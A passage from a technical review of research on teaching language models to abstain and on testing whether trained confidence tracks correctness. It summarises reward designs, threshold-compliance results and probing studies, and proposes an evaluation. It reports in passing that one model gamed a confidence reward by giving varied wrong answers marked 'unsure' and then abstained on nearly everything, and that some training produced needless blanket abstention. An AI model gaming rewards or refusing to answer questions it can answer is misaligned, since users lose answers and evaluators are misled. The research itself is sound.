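The model trained with reinforcement learning answered about the same share of questions at every threshold. It did better than always abstaining at a threshold of 60% and worse at 75% and above. The selector's coverage fell as the threshold rose because a fixed rule compared its score with the threshold.

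Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. If every response is an answer, raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.20, so the comparisons stay the same. The threshold matters only when some responses abstain. If one of four responses is right, two are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention's reward is above the average of the others by 0.32 when τ is 0.65 and by 0.52 when τ is 0.85. A model that rarely mixes answers and abstentions on the same question therefore gets little training in how to use the threshold. Terven and colleagues derive this property but do not claim it caused their results.

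The differences between the four versions were unreliable. Basing the reward on the stated threshold instead of a fixed 75% raised the TriviaQA score by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds but lowered it by about 0.02 with the third. But the selector's advantage over the calibrated filter was between 0.016 and 0.020 with all three seeds.

This doesn't show that selectors are better in general. Each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions, while the selector learned from 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a reward that penalised errors raised Qwen3-14B's TriviaQA score by 0.167 over a reward that treated errors and abstentions alike. On NQ-Open, no method in the main comparison beat always abstaining.

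### Rewards for useful abstention

Terven and colleagues gave every abstention a reward of 0, so a model that outputs "IDK" gets the same reward whether its answer would have been right or wrong. Two other methods address this by sampling several responses to the same question to judge whether abstaining was useful.

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) had the model answer first and then write "sure" or "unsure", and they counted "unsure" as abstaining. They sampled ten answers per question and used a second model to group those with the same meaning. An answer followed by "sure" earned the confidence reward if its group had at least five answers, and one followed by "unsure" earned it if its group had fewer.

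Suppose the model answers the award question ten times without seeing the options, giving Michael Sugeno six times and Kazuo Tanaka four times. The reward favours "sure" after Sugeno and "unsure" after Tanaka. Earlier methods computed a single uncertainty score for the whole question, so they would have treated all ten answers alike.

But the confidence reward measures agreement among the model's answers, not correctness. If six of the ten answers were Tanaka, the reward would favour "sure" after the wrong name. A separate reward for right answers discourages wrong answers, but that reward is the same whether the model writes "sure" or "unsure". Training the post-answer state with the confidence reward would tie the state to the answers the model tends to give, which could strengthen the commitment signal that Kumaran wants to replace.

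An and Xu trained on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, and also tested on three unfamiliar datasets. They compared their method with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to express uncertainty on questions it got wrong. Their reliability score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the model keeps answering questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on those it got wrong.

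For Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning scored 79.0 on Pararel, the training domain, and the new method scored 74.3. On TriviaQA, R-Tuning scored 49.5 and the new method scored 70.8. The model answered 68% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before training, 62% after training with the new method, and 26% after R-Tuning. The drop after R-Tuning came mostly from needless abstention. Testing only on Pararel would have ranked R-Tuning first without revealing this drop.

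When An and Xu removed the separate reward for right answers, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on almost every TriviaQA question. This happened because the model could earn the confidence reward by giving wrong answers that differed from each other and marking them "unsure".

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, used correctness to decide how much to reward an abstention. The model received five Wikipedia passages with each question and replied with either an answer or "I don't know". Each answer earned

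±1 − 0.5 (c − z)²

with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The squared term works as in RLCR, except that c is the average probability of the answer's tokens instead of a stated confidence.

To reward an abstention, the method counts the right and wrong answers among the other responses to the same question. From these counts it estimates q, the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%, starting from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. The abstention then earns 0.5 (2q − 1). If one of the other answers is right and five are wrong, q is about 0.94 and abstaining earns +0.44; with the counts reversed, q is about 0.06 and abstaining earns −0.44. When every response abstains, the reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

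Zhang and colleagues compared CalibraRL with TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They report that CalibraRL usually had higher "truthfulness", but this measure counts every abstention as a success, even a needless one. The counts of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from their results, are more informative.

| Model and test | TruthRL, right | TruthRL, wrong | CalibraRL, right | CalibraRL, wrong |
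|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQ | 33.7 | 19.4 | 26.5 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 68.3 | 18.9 | 60.9 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 24.5 | 22.7 | 20.7 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 31.3 | 26.0 | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 59.7 | 19.3 | 63.2 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 23.9 | 23.4 | 26.3 | 18.5 |

Llama's results changed mostly because it abstained more. On TriviaQA, CalibraRL led it to give about 11 fewer answers per 100 questions, losing 7.4 right answers and avoiding 3.9 wrong ones. That extra abstention was needless by the method's own 50% standard. On HotpotQA the extra abstention was useful, since it lost 3.9 right answers and avoided 7.2 wrong ones. Qwen improved more clearly, giving more right answers and fewer wrong ones on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

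The adaptive reward may account for little of this. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a fixed reward of 0, the average number of right answers minus wrong ones fell by only 0.2 per 100 questions in Llama and 0.6 in Qwen. Differences that small could come from the choice of random seed.

### Abstaining often without following the rule

All these rewards depend on the model being able to learn when an answer is worth the risk. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested whether models change their decisions when the stated risk changes, using 12 checkpoints from three training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a threshold, which was the number of points earned by abstaining, so models should have abstained more when the threshold was higher.

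At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The rule required more abstention at higher thresholds, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

The models were responding to how the prompt offered abstention. A line that permitted abstaining without giving a threshold produced 55% abstention, and a request for brevity produced 9%. Decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. In one checkpoint, for 40% of questions, the model abstained at some threshold but answered at a stricter one. A model that followed the rule using a fixed estimate of correctness, accurate or not, would not do this.

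A model might fail to follow the rule because it lacks a good estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The study tested this by showing the model its own answer and stating the probability that it was correct. At a stated 70%, for example, the model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% one. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Some checkpoints' decisions also depended on their own assessment of the answer, so the test doesn't fully isolate the decision step. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points between the two thresholds.

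These results concern models smaller than GPT-4o. GPT-4o did abstain more as the threshold rose, as did four frontier models in a test the study also cites. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

In the next experiment, the researcher calibrated OLMo 3 7B's own estimate of whether each answer was right, then fine-tuned the model to answer only when this estimate exceeded the stated threshold. The training prompts used thresholds of 50% and 90%. After training, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold and almost none at 75% or above. At the 30% threshold, where it should have answered the most questions, it answered only 17%. At 75%, it withheld about 95% of the right answers for which its earlier estimate had exceeded the threshold.

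Training a second version on four thresholds made coverage fall as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At the 75% threshold, it still did no better than always abstaining. Both versions also mostly stopped abstaining when asked for a reply of a few words. Coverage at the 75% threshold rose from about 1% to over 90% in the first version, and the second answered 93% of questions. The failure to beat always abstaining may not hold for other models, since a single run on Qwen2.5-7B did beat it at 75%, a threshold not seen in training.

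### What each design means for the post-answer state

Filtering requires less of the answering model, which only has to produce an answer and a useful score. In the threshold study, the same 12 checkpoints that had ignored the threshold in the prompt answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions when an external rule applied thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A probe could read the score from a post-answer state trained to track correctness, without the second pass that a separate selector needs. The developer would then have to show that the probe ranks answers better than an equally well-trained selector.

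Kumaran's proposal also requires the model itself to keep the ability to withhold answers. The small checkpoints barely applied the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability of being right, so a more accurate internal estimate might not change their decisions either. Training would have to teach the decision rule as well, using many different penalties and wordings. The illustrative objective in the previous section includes a term for this, but training on very similar targets in the OLMo experiment produced an unreliable rule.

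The timing of the decision to abstain also matters. In CalibraRL, the OLMo experiment and the reinforcement learning by Terven and colleagues, the model writes either an answer or an abstention. When it abstains, there is no post-answer state. The state that determines the choice forms earlier, so rewarding better choices may leave the post-answer state unchanged. An and Xu's format suits the proposal better because the model commits to an answer and then marks it "sure" or "unsure". A developer could keep that format and replace their agreement test with a correctness label.

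Training can change a model's abstention rate without damaging its selectivity. If the model withholds more answers but still ranks them as well as before, a different threshold can restore the old coverage. Training does damage selectivity when it produces blanket refusal, with the extra abstentions falling on right answers about as often as on wrong ones, as they largely did when R-Tuning was tested on unfamiliar questions. Comparing models at the same coverage distinguishes the two cases.

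Whether a fixed abstention threshold makes a model worse depends on what the model could do before training. GPT-4o adjusted, though imperfectly, to the thresholds it was instructed to use, so training that left it with one fixed threshold would remove a useful ability. For the checkpoints that never responded to instructed thresholds, a fixed threshold could be an improvement if it suited the intended use.

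Selection can fail on new data because confidence is miscalibrated or because it no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The selector still ranked NQ-Open answers fairly well, so a few hundred labelled answers from the new source might be enough to recalibrate it. Calibration also transferred badly in the threshold study, which fitted its external rule on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the rule answered 29% of questions and scored lower than abstaining on every question would have. If the ranking fails on new data, recalibration cannot repair it, and the training has taught the model something specific to its training questions.

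## What trained confidence tracks and how to test for anchoring

A model trained on correctness labels may learn to recognise its own errors, or it may learn something that only tends to accompany right answers in the training questions. To find out which, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families to predict their own accuracy, then checked what the predictions tracked on new questions.

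### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

The models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical test MedMCQA, and a set of arithmetic problems, such as 48213 × 87, that the researchers generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, so there were five datasets.

For each question, Yax and colleagues recorded the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, and called this its accuracy. They then gave the model a prompt that asked how likely it was to get the question right, followed by the question and its options. A linear probe turned the last layer's activations h at the end of this prompt into a confidence value, c = σ(v · h). Training minimised

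loss = √(average of (c − accuracy)²)

and adjusted both the probe and a set of LoRA adapters inside the model. The gradient therefore reached the model's internal states, as it would have to in Kumaran's proposal.

To test whether the training carried over to new subjects, the researchers held out whole topics: computer science, history and philosophy from MMLU-Pro; ophthalmology, physiology and skin from MedMCQA; and multiplication by a one-digit number from the arithmetic problems. They looked for topics on which the models did about as well as on the rest, so that differences in difficulty would not explain a gap between training and test results. They trained each model five times on each dataset.

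The correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy on the held-back topics averaged 0.04 before training and 0.73 after, and it rose for every model and dataset. Part of the rise may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the first figure uses a percentage that the model wrote and the second uses the probe. A probe fitted to the original model's activations would show how much of the gain required new weights, but the paper does not include this comparison.

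### Accuracy near the training data, consistency farther away

Yax and colleagues also measured how consistently each model would give the same answer:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p log p. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is right. The award question shows how far accuracy and consistency can diverge.

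| Probabilities the model gives | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% to Sugeno (right), 1% to each other option | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% to Tanaka (wrong), 1% to each other option | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% to each option | 0.25 | 0 |

When the model reliably picks Tanaka, its confidence will be close to zero if confidence follows accuracy. If confidence follows consistency, it will be as high as when the model reliably picks Sugeno.

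On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence formed a U when plotted against accuracy, because it was high on questions the model reliably got right and on many it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was much lower.

Training with squared error explains this shape. Suppose the model puts 97% on one option in 1,000 questions, and that option is right in 800 of them. If the trained network cannot distinguish the 800 correct answers from the 200 errors, the loss is lowest when it predicts the average accuracy, 0.8, for all 1,000 questions. To predict an accuracy below the guessing rate, the network would have to detect that the model's top option is probably wrong.

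The pattern reversed on the sums, where Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The next table shows the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, averaged over all ten models. A positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. The last column comes from a second set of training runs with the probe halfway up the network.

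| Training questions | Test questions | Probe at the last layer | Probe at the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | Held-back topics from the same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Sums | Held-back sums | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Sums | MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. One-digit multiplication closely resembles the other sums, while ophthalmology has less in common with dentistry. They measured how similar each test question was to its 100 nearest training questions, and found that confidence moved from accuracy towards consistency as the distance grew (a correlation of 0.49). Sums made up 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions, so the effect of distance is hard to separate from effects specific to arithmetic. For instance, the adapted network might have become better at the sums than the original model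 whose accuracy it was predicting.

The way confidence changed during training supports their explanation. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence tracked consistency early on. With more training, it tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on held-out topics. The models had learned how well they did on particular questions, which helped little on other subjects.

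Consistency is closely related to log-probability confidence, since both come from the probabilities of the options. Training a confidence state on correctness might therefore make it about as good, on unfamiliar subjects, as a signal researchers can already compute. That could still be an improvement for a model like Gemma 4, whose phrase ratings on SimpleQA were far worse than its log-probabilities. Confidence at that level would not have caught the error in the award example.

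The middle-layer results matter most for Kumaran's proposal, because later tokens cannot use the last layer's output at an earlier position. With the probe at the middle layer, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.55 instead of 0.73, and even on the sums, confidence no longer tracked accuracy much better than it tracked consistency. Yax and colleagues suggest that tracking accuracy requires information available only in later layers. This result may not apply to a state formed after the answer, which can also reflect which option the model chose.

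The study also differs from the proposal in that its prompt asks for confidence before the model answers. There is therefore no post-answer state, and the prediction concerns the question rather than a particular answer. Another difference is that the adapted models lost the ability to answer questions. A developer would have to switch the adapters off to get an answer, which would then come from the model's original states.

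### What a correctness probe may be reading

A probe that detects only question difficulty can look good at recognising errors. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and half the questions are easy. This probe will reach an AUROC of 0.81 across all the answers. But if the model answers the award question twice, once with Sugeno and once with Tanaka, the probe will give both answers the same score. Among answers to a single question, its AUROC is 0.5.

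*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) measured both kinds of ranking in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, using only responses that had not yet stated a conclusion. Across questions, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, however, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the puzzle did about as well as the activations.

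Kirin then compared right and wrong responses to the same puzzle, which removes difficulty as an explanation. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, but the result is clearly above chance. A separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the visible text also contained much of the information.

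A probe can also work in one domain and fail in another. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took activations at the end of trivia questions, before the model answered. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model went on to get wrong from the average for those it got right. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting direction also predicted whether the model would correctly name the country a city is in, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.88. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.60.

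The same direction reached 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so the failure seems to concern problems that take several steps, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe it as a gap between factual and arithmetic correctness. Directions trained separately on each dataset worked reasonably well on that dataset, which suggests the activations hold some information about success on word problems that the trivia direction misses.

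Their comparison of the activations with a text-only classifier shows why new domains are a better test than new questions of the same kind. The classifier's only input was a numerical summary of each question's text from an unrelated model. It predicted success on trivia better than the activations did in five of the six models, but on the city questions its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.71, below that of the activations in every model.

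The direction was also related to abstention. Some models replied "I don't know" even when the prompt pressed for an answer, and the questions they did this on lay at the low end of the direction, below most questions the models got wrong. This may be partly because the researchers counted such replies as wrong when they built the direction. The result still suggests that training a state along a correctness direction could change how often a model abstains, even though Kumaran's probes for correctness and the decision were nearly at right angles in Gemma 4.

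Ghosh and colleagues included a text-only comparison in their October 2026 study of confidence measures. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would agree with each other, not whether they would be right. In 9 of 11 factual conditions, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question, a result that would have looked like early self-knowledge without the comparison.

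They also found that a low calibration error can hide a weak signal. The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, and resolution measures how well the signal sorts answers into groups with different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is the same for every signal on the same questions. On 842 questions, calibrated verbal confidence had a better ECE (0.037) than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score. The ECE of verbal confidence was low mostly because it stayed near the models' average accuracy of 28%.

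A probe that predicts correctness well overall can still miss most errors of one kind. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* sorted wrong solutions by whether fresh attempts from each stage of the reasoning could still succeed. A calibrated correctness probe on Qwen3-8B had an overall AUROC of 0.81. But when one step had ruined a recoverable attempt, the probe rated 81% of the wrong solutions at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of those that remained recoverable throughout.

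The first probe scored a ruined solution above a recoverable one 76% of the time. A second probe on the same activations, with different labels and a different training design, did so 40% of the time, which reversed the order. The result of probing a state therefore depends partly on how the probe is trained.

### A test for anchoring

We need several kinds of evidence from the same model to show that training has anchored the post-answer state to correctness while keeping abstention selective. Each kind rules out a different way that training could appear to succeed.

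Researchers should first train new probes on the post-answer state of both the original and the trained model, using the same probe design and the same questions. The probe used in training is not enough, because the model may have learned to satisfy it without representing correctness any better. Since probe design affects the result, researchers should fix it in advance and choose a layer that later tokens can use. They should also compare the probes with a text-only classifier and with log-probability confidence, to see whether the state adds information beyond these baselines.

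The test also needs enough questions to keep sampling error small. With 2,000 questions, as in Kumaran's work on Gemma 4, an AUROC of 0.66 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.02. With 100 questions, the margin is about ±0.1, which is larger than many of the improvements researchers might hope to find.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the information that the probes detect by editing the post-answer state and checking for changes in both the confidence report and the decision to show or withhold the answer. They can swap this state between answers with low and high correctness estimates, adapting the swaps that Kumaran and colleagues made between trials.

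After successful training, inserting the state from another answer should move both the report and the decision towards that state's estimate. If only the report moves, training has improved what the model tells users but not when it abstains. Swaps between answers with similar estimates, and swaps at the next token, should change little. The two answers in each swap should have led to the same decision before training; otherwise, the swap might carry over the old commitment signal.

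Confident errors need a separate score because in these cases the model is consistent but wrong. Researchers could take only the answers to which the original model gave, say, at least 95% probability, and measure how well the trained state separates right from wrong among them. A state that only reproduces consistency would have an AUROC near 0.5 in this group, even if its AUROC over all answers were high. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would show whether the state tracks more than the question's difficulty.

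Researchers should repeat these measurements on subjects left out of training, including problems that take several steps, and report the results for each subject separately. An average over familiar and unfamiliar subjects could hide the failure that Yax and colleagues found. Yax and colleagues also point out that a model can learn a false claim from its training text as firmly as a true one, so both may produce the same internal signal. Some confident errors may therefore be impossible to detect. A confidence state that misses them would track the model's beliefs more than the truth, though it could still support useful abstention.

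A fair test of abstention compares the models' coverage, the share of answers each one shows, at equal error rates. Suppose the original model shows 60% of its answers, of which 20% are wrong, and the trained model shows 40%, of which 12% are wrong. If the original model could show 45% of its answers at the same 12% error rate, training has made abstention less selective, even though the trained model's error rate is lower. Researchers can compare the models across the full range of coverage by taking the difference between each model's raw scores for showing and withholding an answer, and moving the cut-off. The decision–truth gap cannot replace this comparison, because worse decisions can also close the gap.

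Even when error rates are equal, the model may not pick a sensible cut-off by itself. To test this, researchers have to vary the stated penalty for an error, including penalties and wordings not used in training, and compare the model's score with the scores for always answering and always abstaining. Stating the penalty after the answer keeps the post-answer state the same each time.

In one format used by Ghosh and colleagues, models' reported confidence often conflicted with their decisions to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0, so a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 67%. When asked to give their confidence as a number, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but they passed on 27% of those same questions. The study used only one penalty, so it could not show whether the models' decisions would change with the size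 of the penalty.

Finally, researchers should measure answer accuracy and self-correction. A model can make its confidence more accurate by giving worse answers and rating them low, and the adapters in the study by Yax and colleagues show that training for confidence alone can destroy the ability to answer. Correctness labels also do nothing to protect self-correction, which researchers can test by comparing how many errors the original and trained models fix on a second attempt.

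### Which parts published studies have met

Published work covers most of these parts separately, often in models that nobody had trained for confidence.

| Part of the test | Closest published result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| New probes before and after training | Yax and colleagues trained a probe and adapters together and tested them on new topics | New probes on the post-answer state of the original and trained models |
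| Editing the state and observing the report | Kumaran and colleagues did this in untrained models | The same edits after training |
| Editing the state and observing the decision | Kumaran steered Gemma 4 at the point of decision | Edits to the stored state itself |
| Confident errors and unseen domains | Yax and colleagues found high confidence in many reliable errors on new topics | The same test on a state formed after the answer |
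| Coverage at equal error rates | Kirin used a probe to filter answers and raised accuracy by 4.2 points at 70% coverage | The model's own decisions, at matched error rates |
| Varying the cost of errors | Terven and colleagues, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the stated threshold | A model with a trained post-answer state |
| Answer accuracy | Yang and colleagues added a correctness loss at the end of each solution with little change in accuracy | Accuracy and abstention in the same trained model |
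| Self-correction | Kumaran and colleagues measured it in untrained Gemma 3 | Self-correction after confidence training |

These results cannot be combined, because a model that passes one test may fail another. The public models from LaSeR, Yang and colleagues' method, would be a practical starting point for a combined test. They can still solve problems, and researchers could run the editing and abstention tests on them without more training.
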